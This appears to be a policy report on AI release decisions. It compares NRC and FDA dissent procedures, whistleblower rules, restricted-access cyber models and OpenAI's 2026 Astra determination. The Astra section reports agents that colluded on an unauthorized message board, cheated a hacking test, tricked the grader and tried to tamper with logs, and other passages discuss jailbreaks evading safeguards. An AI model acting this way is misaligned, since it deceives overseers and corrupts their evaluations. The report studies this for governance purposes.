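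In 2008 researchers discovered the Shoreline fault about 600 meters from Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant with two reactors on the California coast. The plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, later calculated that this fault and two others nearby could shake the plant with a peak acceleration of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. One of the earthquakes used in the plant's original design had a peak of 0.4 g.

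Michael Peck, then the NRC's senior resident inspector at the plant, argued that the reactors should not run until the owner showed that their safety equipment met the license requirements for the stronger shaking. He filed a non-concurrence in 2012 and a Differing Professional Opinion in July 2013.

NRC managers considered the plant safe because it had already been evaluated for an earthquake on the larger Hosgri fault, with peak shaking of 0.75 g, and the newly studied faults would shake it less. Peck replied that the Hosgri evaluation had used less cautious engineering assumptions than the license required for the 0.4 g earthquake, so passing the Hosgri evaluation did not prove that the plant would pass the other.

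The responsible office director rejected Peck's opinion in May 2014, and the executive director for operations rejected the appeal that September, almost 14 months after Peck had filed the opinion. By then the Associated Press had obtained and reported on the confidential document. The NRC published the case file soon after the appeal decision.

The plant kept running, but the procedure made the agency explain why it thought the Hosgri comparison was the right one, and outsiders could read an inspector's detailed argument against it. The owner submitted a new study of earthquake hazards in 2015 because the NRC had asked every US plant for one after the Fukushima accident, not because of Peck's dissent.

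Much of this dispute was about which standard to apply rather than how strong the shaking would be. Reviewers of Model M could likewise agree that the bypass share is 10% but disagree about whether to compare the added risk with a fixed limit or ask what further safeguards are practicable. More test data would not resolve that disagreement, but a written dissent would show the decision-maker that the decision involves choosing a standard.

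### The approval of eteplirsen

Eteplirsen is a drug for some patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease in which boys lack dystrophin, a protein that protects their muscles. The drug's maker, Sarepta Therapeutics, relied mainly on a trial with 12 boys. In a later study, average dystrophin levels rose from 0.16% of normal to 0.44% after 48 weeks of treatment. FDA reviewers doubted that such a small increase would help patients. An outside advisory committee voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market before a trial has confirmed its benefit.

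Janet Woodcock, the director of the FDA's drug center, decided in July 2016 to approve the drug anyway. She thought the increase in dystrophin was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Ellis Unger, who led the office responsible for the review, appealed within days.

The dispute board's chair, Luciana Borio, strongly criticized the evidence. But the commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock's scientific judgment and let the decision stand in September. The FDA approved the drug three days later. The appeal took about two months.

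The FDA published the internal memoranda with the approval. They showed that Woodcock had told the board that Sarepta needed capital to keep developing such drugs, although a company's finances are not part of the legal test for whether a drug works. Califf agreed with the critics that an earlier scientific article about the drug needed to be corrected or retracted. A few weeks later the insurer Anthem declined to cover eteplirsen because it considered the benefit unproven. Anthem might have done so without the memoranda, but their publication let doctors, patients and insurers see how closely divided the agency had been.

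An official above the original decision-maker made the final decision, as at Diablo Canyon. But Unger's appeal mainly tested whether Woodcock had followed the process and considered the evidence. A company that copied this system could release Model M over a well-founded objection as long as its chief executive had followed the process and considered the objection.

These cases are well known partly because the dissenters lost, so they may make the procedures look weaker than they are. Joram Hopenfeld's dissent did affect research at the NRC, but only after ten years. Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, began raising concerns about cracked tubes in nuclear steam generators in 1991, and in 2001 an NRC advisory committee concluded that several of his concerns deserved further work.

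### Do employees trust the procedures?

According to Nuclear News, NRC staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or less, although the agency makes thousands of decisions. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said many of the disputes matter little for safety. The low number could mean that informal discussion resolves most disagreements, or that employees keep serious ones to themselves.

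Surveys give some support to the second explanation. In a 2002 survey for the NRC's inspector general, only about half of employees felt it was safe to speak up. The health department's inspector general published a survey of FDA drug reviewers in 2003, in which 18% said they had felt pressure to approve a drug despite their reservations. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, surveyed FDA scientists in 2006, and about 40% of respondents feared retaliation if they publicly expressed concerns about public health. But only about one in six of the scientists it contacted replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so.

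These surveys are all old, and the agencies have changed their procedures since. Audits have also found more practical problems. NRC OIG's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* recommended that managers define what they expect from the process and explain it clearly to staff. A later NRC review of both procedures collected employees' concerns and drafted recommendations to address the most common ones.

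Official figures on retaliation are reassuring but hard to interpret, because they leave out anyone who was too frightened to object. In a letter about supervisors' compliance with whistleblower protections, Nieh reported that the NRC had no confirmed violations in the 2025 fiscal year.

### What AI companies offer

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in 2024, after former employees revealed that under its exit agreements they could lose vested shares if they criticized the company. Employees can report concerns internally, including through an anonymous hotline, and remain free to contact government agencies. The *Preparedness Framework* lets them use the policy to report possible violations of it or concerns about how OpenAI carries it out. The company promises to track and investigate such reports.

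This channel works best for misconduct. If OpenAI tested Model M exactly as its framework requires, a reviewer who thought the committee had misread the results might have no violation to report. OpenAI documents the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasons, but its framework does not require members who disagree to write a separate opinion, or the chief executive to reply to them. The closest thing to the NRC's procedures is the dissent report that OpenAI introduced for training runs in September 2026, because the training team must respond to it. But OpenAI assigns someone to write that report, and a person told to look for flaws may argue less forcefully than one who believes the model is dangerous.

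Under the policy Anthropic adopted in May 2025, staff can anonymously report possible violations to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promised to protect them from retaliation and to let them report the officer's own conduct to the board. This matters because the officer was also one of the two people who approved releases. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

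| Procedure | Who answers the dissenter | Time goal | Highest appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC non-concurrence | A manager above the signing official | 11 to 15 business days | None, but the employee can file a Differing Professional Opinion |
| NRC Differing Professional Opinion | The head of the responsible office | 11 to 21 business days | Executive director for operations or the commissioners |
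| FDA appeal | The next manager up | Varies by center | The FDA's commissioner, mainly on process |
| OpenAI's framework | Whoever investigates the report | None stated | None stated |
| Anthropic's 2025 policy | The Responsible Scaling Officer | None stated | The board, if the report concerns the officer |

### Legal protection

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate about a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief officers and directors at least every quarter. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act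 since August 2026.

The California law leaves two gaps for someone like Model M's dissenting reviewer. An added risk of 0.8 in 1,000, against a limit of 0.5, might not count as a "specific and substantial danger", especially if other experts put it at 0.4. The law also does not list private evaluators among the recipients, even those the company has hired. Other employment laws might protect an employee who spoke to one, but the employee could not be sure of that beforehand.

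### The dismissals at OpenAI

The best-known dispute so far centered on communication with an outside evaluator. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' accounts.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, but it did not say what they had shared.

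Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he was given no further details. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, he was careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

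Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages, the rules, and how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee doing valuable safety work can still break a confidentiality rule, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient.

Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could discourage dissent. The NRC defines a "chilling effect" by whether employees reasonably perceive that managers suppress or punish differing views, regardless of what the managers intended. An employee who knows only that colleagues lost their jobs after talking to METR may tell METR less. OpenAI could make this less likely by explaining what kind of disclosure it punished, without revealing the sensitive information.

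The NRC's rules would not have prevented such a dispute, because they allow managers to discipline a dissenter for unrelated reasons. But an NRC employee who suspects retaliation can complain to the agency's inspector general or to a separate federal body, the Office of Special Counsel. The three researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's own oversight groups.

Others left by choice. The Center for AI Safety reported in September that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On October 8, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio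 urged safety-minded employees to leave the leading companies.

A resignation can draw more attention than a memo, but nobody at the company has to answer it point by point. It also removes someone who could have objected to the next release. Bengio's advice makes sense if employees have no real influence and their presence mainly reassures the public. It would be harder to justify at a company where a written dissent could delay a launch.

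### What a dissent record for AI would need

An AI company could combine the strongest parts of the two agencies' systems and add some protections that they lack:

- Anyone who prepared or reviewed the evidence can file, including outside assessors.
- The decision-maker reads the dissent and answers it in writing before release.
- Nobody can alter or remove the dissent, and reviewers who withdraw have to give a reason.
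- The dissenter can appeal to board members who took no part in the decision.
- The board's safety committee and any outside assessors automatically receive a copy.
- An investigator from outside the company examines complaints of retaliation.
- The company sets a date to check which side was right.

For Model M, the record might concern the weakness that its filters and monitoring share:

| Entry | Illustrative content |
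|---|---|
| Disputed claim | Monitoring misses 40% of the attackers who get past the refusals and filters |
| Objection | It missed 12 of the 15 testers who got past them, so the bypass share is about 20% |
| Consequence | The release adds 0.8 in 1,000, above the limit of 0.5 |
| What would change the reviewer's mind | A new test in which monitoring misses no more than half of such testers |
| Decision-maker's answer | The testers knew how the monitoring worked, and most attackers will not |
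| Check | Repeat the test within three months with people who lack inside knowledge |

The decision-maker's answer may be wrong, but the company can test it. If monitoring also misses most of the new testers, the board will know that the reviewer was right and the reason for overruling the objection was bad. Over several releases, such records would show whose judgments to trust. They could also supply the questions with known answers required for performance-weighted pooling.

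### Secrecy, delay and lawsuits

A dissent about safeguards may describe exactly how to defeat them, so publishing it in full could help attackers. The NRC faces the same problem with plant security. Its staff mark the sensitive parts of a dissent and can publish a redacted version. An AI company could give the full text to its board and assessors, and tell the public only that a reviewer dissented, which claim the reviewer disputed, and how the company responded. Executives should not control the redactions alone, because they could remove embarrassing passages along with dangerous ones.

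Delay is a more serious objection. An AI company that adopted the NRC's old goal of resolving dissents within 135 business days might release its next model before resolving a dissent about the last one. Congress has told the NRC to keep any delay from dissents in proportion to their importance for safety. Industry observers share the concern. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) describes a workshop where former commissioners, senior leaders and staff spent part of one session on improving the dissent process.

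How long a release waits should depend on the importance of the objection. Suppose again that Model M would prevent 20 deaths a year and that a severe event would kill 10,000 people. If the dissenter is right, releasing the model would also cause 8 expected deaths a year. A three-week delay would leave about 1.2 deaths unprevented and avoid about 0.5, a net loss of 0.7 lives. But if the company used those weeks to halve the added risk, it would prevent 4 expected deaths a year and make up the loss about nine weeks after release. The delay is worthwhile if the objection could lead to such a repair, but not if it could not change anything.

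A company could screen objections within a day or two and hold a release only for those that, if correct, would mean the risk exceeds its limit. The FDA's default of continuing work during an appeal suits minor disputes. For serious ones, an AI company has more reason to wait, because it cannot take back help that a model has already given to an attacker. A dissenter should not be able to delay the release again by repeating an objection without new evidence. The NRC's screening already prevents this kind of repetition.

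The last objection is that plaintiffs could use a written dissent to show that the company knew of a danger. The comparison with the NRC and the FDA is weaker here, because US law shields federal agencies, but not AI companies, from most claims for damages over this kind of judgment.

Dissent could be used against a company in court even if the company refused to record it, since employees would still express their doubts in messages and testimony that a court could obtain. An unanswered warning would help the plaintiff, but a reasoned answer written before the release could help the company show that it took care. Companies may instead send dissents through their lawyers to make them legally privileged. That could keep an objection out of court, but also hide it from the outside assessors best placed to judge whether it was right.

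## Approving with conditions or restricted access

Model M's three reviewers disagree about releasing it to everyone, but the company could instead release it to fewer people, with fewer functions, or for a shorter time. All three might accept a narrower approval even if none of them changes their estimate.

### Six conditions and what they change

For misuse, the added risk is the added risk without safeguards multiplied by the bypass share. Conditions affect different parts of that calculation.

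| Condition | What it changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted users only | Lowers the bypass share, because most attackers never get an account | Attackers pass the vetting or borrow an account |
| Narrower functions | Lowers the added risk without safeguards, because the product offers attackers less | Attackers find a harmful use for a permitted function |
| Rate limits | Lower the bypass share if attackers give up before they get enough help | Attackers are patient or have several accounts |
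| Gradual widening | Lowers the bypass share at first, but each new stage raises it | The company follows a timetable whatever the evidence |
| Time-limited approval | Neither term, only how long the risk lasts | Renewal becomes routine |
| Approval pending further evidence | Neither term, only how well the company knows them | The evidence arrives late or never |

The last two conditions are easy to overrate. If the reviewer who estimated a 40% bypass share is right, approving Model M for three months adds a risk of 0.4 in 1,000, compared with 1.6 in 1,000 for a full year (all of Model M's numbers are illustrative). One such approval stays below the limit of 0.5 in 1,000, but that limit covers a whole year, and two approvals in a row would exceed it.

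### Model M with vetted users

Suppose the company offers Model M only to vetted organizations, and the vetting keeps out 95% of capable attackers. Each reviewer's estimate then falls by 95%.

| Added yearly risk, in 1,000 | Reviewer who says 5% | Reviewer who says 10% | Reviewer who says 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Vetting keeps out 95% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Vetting keeps out 60% | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
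| Vetting keeps out 95%, no other safeguards | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Vetting keeps out 80%, no other safeguards | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If vetting keeps out 95% of attackers, as the company assumed, all three reviewers approve, although they still disagree about the bypass share. Even the most pessimistic reviewer would object only if vetting kept out less than about 69% of attackers.

That margin disappears if the company removes other safeguards for vetted users, as real programs often do so that security professionals can work without constant refusals. Every attacker who gets an account then gets help, so the reviewers' dispute over the bypass share no longer matters, and the vetting alone must keep out at least 87.5% of attackers. The same is true if the safeguards stay but the people clever enough to pass the vetting can also defeat them.

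A company may also sell a protected version to everyone and an unprotected version to vetted users. The middle reviewer estimates that the general version adds a risk of 0.4 in 1,000 and the vetted version adds 0.2 in 1,000, so each would pass separately. But if the safeguards and the vetting fail independently, 14.5% of attackers get help from at least one version, and the combined added risk is 0.58 in 1,000, which is over the limit.

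### Project Glasswing

Anthropic sells its most capable models this way. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a group of organizations it called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations got access. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available (Fortune, 2026), but it hoped to release models of that class widely once new safeguards were in place.

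Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that about 150 more organizations would join the project if they met its security requirements. Anthropic chose them mainly by how much harm an attack on their software could do. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The first partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic said a general release would need "highly robust" safeguards, but did not specify how robust. It said it had not yet built such safeguards and knew of no other developer that had.

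Anthropic then widened access by releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that blocked security work an attacker could also use, and by offering narrower functions based on the restricted model. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explained that the riskiest behavior occurs when users can steer a model directly. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product can have Mythos scan their own code and suggest repairs, but can't ask it to write an attack. This condition seems sensible, but a list of flaws is also useful to attackers, so the product has to make sure that customers scan only code they are responsible for.

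By the fall, security teams could apply for access to Mythos itself. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, each with its own evidence requirements. Every tier still prohibits activities such as extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, and the safeguards for biology stay on. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic normally keeps users' data for 30 days to check for misuse, although some customers are exempt.

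### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI began a similar pilot in February 2026, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By April it was focusing less on restricting what its models could do and more on verifying who used them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

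In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) made wider access depend on improvements in user identity checks, limits on approved uses, and monitoring. These are the right things to examine, but OpenAI attached no measurements to them and only expected access to broaden as they improved.

The program now has two main tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced testing, which can include building working attacks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models carried out advanced requests, such as getting around a login system. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. With Blue access, which removed the separate systems that screen requests, the rate rose only to 2.0% because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for Red customers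 that OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

Blue access may be notably less safe than ordinary access, even though the first two figures differ only slightly. In OpenAI's earlier test with a universal jailbreak and the blocking systems switched off, GPT-5.6 kept nearly all its hacking ability. A Blue customer with such a jailbreak might face little more than monitoring and the threat of losing the account.

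OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5. Researchers used it to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, 588 of them previously unknown (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). A small group of Red customers got the model first, with the rest to follow over the coming weeks. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training matters because vetting keeps out malicious people but doesn't address misalignment.

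| Tier | Who can apply | What it permits | Notable conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Defensive work, such as analyzing malware and checking flaws | Identity check and basic account security |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized attacks and development of attack tools | Up to 75 users; proof of professional work; background checks |
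| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Up to 25 users; review in collaboration with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organizations and individuals | Defensive work with fewer refusals on some models | Identity check; standard safeguards on the newest general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Advanced security tests with specialized models | No access for customers or other outsiders |
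| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Approved Red organizations | OpenAI's most advanced security model | Separate approval and a verified security setup |

Some of these conditions are stronger than others. Anthropic asks organizations to attest that they meet its security requirements, which is weaker than an inspection. A cap of 75 users is easier to enforce because software can count accounts. OpenAI also requires an administrator to turn on reduced refusals for particular users or projects, so approval does not automatically give every employee a less protected model.

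### How restricted access has failed

Glasswing's restrictions failed on the first day. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, a small group on a private Discord channel reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems by guessing its web address. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for a contractor and that the group based its guess on leaked knowledge of Anthropic's past practices. The group still had access about two weeks after the launch. It had not used the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic found no evidence of harm to its core systems.

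The group did not need to deceive anyone who vetted Glasswing's partners, so a calculation that counts only attackers who pass the vetting would have missed this route. Suppose the vetted version of Model M has no other safeguards and normally adds a risk of 0.2 in 1,000 a year. If a leak gave every capable attacker access for one month, and the risk were spread evenly over the year, the year's total would be 0.52 in 1,000, which is over the limit.

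Governments can also change the conditions. The United States issued an export control directive in 2026 that suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organizations with the government's approval. The suspension shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly, and that defenders who rely on the model can lose it with little warning.

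### Accelerated approval of medicines

Medicine has a much longer record of approval pending further evidence. Since 1992, the FDA has granted accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumor, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or feel better. The FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails or the company does not pursue it diligently.

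Many of these trials ran late. The US health department's inspector general reported in 2022 that 104 of the 278 drug applications with accelerated approval had unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of the 104, at least one trial had passed its original completion date, in the worst case by almost 12 years. The FDA approved eteplirsen, a muscular dystrophy drug, over its reviewers' objections in 2016. The drug's confirmatory trial was due by 2021 but was still running in 2023.

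Liu, Kesselheim and Scheffer Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, the FDA had given 29 of them regular approval, companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 were unresolved. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better in only 20 of the 46 cases, so the FDA had given some uses regular approval without evidence of the benefit that patients care about most.

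Withdrawing an approval can be slow even after a clear failure. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019, a trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit, and the agency's drug center proposed withdrawal the next year. The manufacturer contested the proposal, and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023.

Congress changed the rules in December 2022. The FDA may now require that the confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug. It must set the trial's conditions by the time of approval, and these can include enrollment targets and a completion date. Companies have to report their progress about every six months. Failing to pursue a trial diligently is now a violation in itself, and the FDA can withdraw approval through a faster procedure.

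The most useful change for an AI company to copy is the requirement to start the trial before approval. A company has much more reason to finish a test when the release depends on it than when the product is already earning money. The European Union goes further by limiting its conditional approvals of medicines to one year, so the company has to apply for renewal, whereas an American accelerated approval continues until someone ends it.

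Unlike deaths in a drug trial, severe AI events are too rare to count. Model M's developer would therefore have to specify a test of the bypass share, such as having outside testers try new attacks.

### Risk-management programs for dangerous drugs

The FDA restricts who can take a drug through Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS), which Congress authorized in 2007. Accelerated approval does not by itself impose such restrictions. A REMS can require doctors or pharmacies to be certified, patients to join a registry, or patients to take a laboratory test before a pharmacy supplies the drug. The manufacturer normally has to assess at 18 months, three years and seven years whether the program works.

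Such programs can fail even when everyone appears to follow the procedure. One REMS covered fast-acting fentanyl products, which can kill people whose bodies are not used to opioids. Doctors had to enroll and agree to prescribe them only to patients who already tolerated opioids. *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy for Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl Products* (Rollman et al., 2019) reported that between about 35% and 55% of patients prescribed these products did not already tolerate opioids. Enrollment showed only that doctors had agreed to the rule. An AI company that vets an organization once and then relies on its promises could also mistake agreement for compliance.

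The FDA also removes conditions. In 2025 it ended the REMS for clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells, after concluding that the program was no longer necessary. The agency expected the change to make the drug easier to get, because pharmacies would no longer need confirmation of patients' blood tests. Unnecessary restrictions also do harm, so an AI company should have to justify keeping a restriction as well as lifting one.

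### Drift toward permanent release

The delayed drug trials are good evidence that temporary approvals tend to last. Once customers have built their work around a product, withdrawing it disrupts that work and loses the company money.

Access to restricted AI models has so far mostly widened. Glasswing grew from about 50 organizations to about 200 in two months. OpenAI began GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the US government's request, but already planned general availability within weeks (*GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026). Rapid widening isn't necessarily wrong, since a company may learn what it needs quickly. But if the company announces the next stage on the first day, outsiders cannot tell which result would have stopped the expansion.

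Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without adequate safeguards. Restricting its own model would then protect fewer people. Restricted access gives defenders a head start, but this helps only if they use the time to repair flaws, and Anthropic already regarded verifying and repairing flaws, not finding them, as the bottleneck.

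### Large firms and everyone else

Restricted access gives a commercial advantage to those who get in. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) argues that vetting protects companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts, while the independent maintainers of the open-source software those companies depend on lack corporate defense budgets. OpenAI also lets companies such as Accenture, IBM and Cisco build its restricted models into the products and services they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

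The companies have partly addressed this. Individuals, including open-source maintainers, can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, which has a two-day target for decisions. A small testing firm can qualify for the Red Team tier with a year-old business registration, two certified testers and a recent example of its work. Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for open-source security, but credits don't pay maintainers for their time checking and repairing flaws. Individuals still can't apply for either company's more permissive tiers.

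Excluding legitimate users also reduces the safety benefit of a release. Suppose vetting keeps half of medical researchers from using Model M, so it prevents 10 deaths a year instead of 20. If the true bypass share is 10%, a general release prevents 16 more deaths than it is expected to cause, and a release to vetted users only 9.8 more. If the share is 40%, the figures are 4 and 9.2. Restriction is therefore better on the pessimist's estimate of 40% but not on the middle estimate of 10%. The FDA has to consider this kind of loss when it designs a REMS, because the law prohibits it from unduly burdening patients' access.

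### What limited use can teach

A trial without incidents among vetted users is weak evidence that a general release would be safe. The company chose these users because they are unlikely to attack anyone, so they rarely test the safeguards as an attacker would. If they also work with fewer safeguards, the trial provides little evidence of how well the public version's safeguards would work.

A developer can still learn from limited use how often the model exceeds its instructions in real work, whether monitoring raises too many false alarms, and how quickly staff respond to problems. It can also test its vetting. Suppose Model M's developer has 60 testers apply with false identities and accepts 3. The estimated share of attackers admitted is 5%, and the 95% upper bound is about 12.4%, just under the 12.5% allowed if no other safeguards apply to vetted users. With four acceptances, the upper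 bound would exceed that limit.

To learn about a general release, the company has to test the version it intends to release. Outside testers can attack that version while vetted users work with their own version. Two of Model M's three reviewers would already approve a general release, so the tests should focus on the third reviewer's doubts, such as whether attackers can buy a jailbreak.

### Setting the triggers in advance

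Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a user's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. This lets it act quickly against an abuser, but doesn't commit it to do anything if the program as a whole proves weaker than expected. A trigger for the whole program needs a measurement, a threshold, a deadline and a named person who must act. It should also state what happens if the evidence is never produced, since that was the most common failure in accelerated approval.

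| Decision | Illustrative trigger for Model M |
|---|---|
| Widen to everyone | New tests of the public version bring the average of the reviewers' bypass shares to 12.5% or less |
| Keep the restrictions | The tests are complete, but the average is still above 12.5% |
| Let approval lapse | Outside testers have not reported within six months |
| Restore the other safeguards | The upper bound on the share of attackers who pass vetting exceeds 12.5% |
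| Suspend access | Outsiders reach the model and staff cannot shut them out within 24 hours, or monitoring stops working |

Someone other than the product team should take the measurements, and the board's safety committee should have to approve any change to a trigger after launch. Otherwise the company could respond to a bad result by moving the threshold. If a change undermines the justification in a European Model Report, the company has to update that report.

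The company needs a plan for withdrawing access. A hospital that uses Model M to find flaws in its systems could be less safe if access ended overnight, so the company could first limit the hospital to a narrower function, such as suggesting repairs. A leak that attackers are already exploiting would justify an immediate shutdown. The company can't restrict or end access in these ways if it has published the model's weights.

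## How OpenAI judged its Astra models in 2026

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI released two models from its Astra family and shelved a third. The first release exposed a gap in the company's written process. If a model reached the Critical level, the 2025 *Preparedness Framework* required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified which safeguards would be enough. OpenAI had not specified those safeguards when Astra appeared to reach that level in cybersecurity.

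### The July break-in

In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating and published a report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) explains that about 1,200 agents, each running in its own sealed environment, used an unauthorized message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then worked for days to trick the scoring system into accepting it, and tried to tamper with logs.

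OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the break-in, and believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. But the company had not applied those safeguards to this test. It had focused its monitoring on models that employees were using and on its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work.

The investigators reported that, apart from redactions they pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the report was posted as *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, still objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has.

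### The finding of August 7 and a partial halt

On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes what followed but does not name the person or committee that made the determination.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Smaller-scale training and some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter controls. Many other Astra workloads stayed paused until they met new security requirements. These included stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model, and network controls meant to prevent a single breach from opening a route to the internet.

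OpenAI treats a model as over a threshold when it can't rule out that the model has crossed it. Read literally, its framework therefore required all further development of Astra to stop on August 7, and OpenAI did not go that far. The company has a reasonable defense, since it could not test safeguards for Astra without running the model, and it gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to the new environments. But it allowed more than safety testing.

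It is also unclear how much the Critical finding contributed to the pause. The August post attributes the slowdown to both the break-in and the finding, whereas *Path to Astra* describes the two-week pause as a response to the break-in. Neither gives the dates of the pause.

The new monitoring rules were more demanding than the framework. They covered all reinforcement learning and all tests with software tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. From August 7 they also covered all other internal use of Astra with tools. The monitoring system's most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Whoever wants to continue therefore has the burden of proof, which isn't the case when the chief executive decides whether to release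 a model.

### A standard published with its own verdict

*Path to Astra*, published on September 1, contains the nearest thing to the missing standard. For a model with Astra's abilities, OpenAI now required safeguards against two dangers:

- Malicious users might use the model to attack well-protected critical systems. The safeguards must "robustly prevent" them from developing attacks on previously unknown flaws there, or from carrying out whole attacks on such targets.
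- The model might take harmful actions that nobody authorized. It must meet a very high standard of alignment, and the safeguards must rapidly detect and contain any such action that could do significant harm.

These requirements are more specific than "sufficiently minimize", because a tester can tell from them which attacks to attempt. But OpenAI did not define "robustly" or "rapidly" with numbers, and it declared in the same post that Astra had met the standard, only 25 days after the finding. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run on August 28, four days before outsiders could read the requirements.

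A company that writes a standard while a finished model is waiting can, even without intending to, write one that the model's safeguards already meet. OpenAI could have published its requirements in mid-August, while it was still testing, and invited criticism before deciding. It could answer that nobody in 2025 knew enough to write a useful standard, and that it learned from the break-in to take the second danger more seriously. That explains why the standard came late, but not why it had to appear together with the verdict.

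OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that the strongest case for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AI systems, though he says this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). His argument supports giving Astra to defenders early, but it is a weaker case for releasing the model to everyone.

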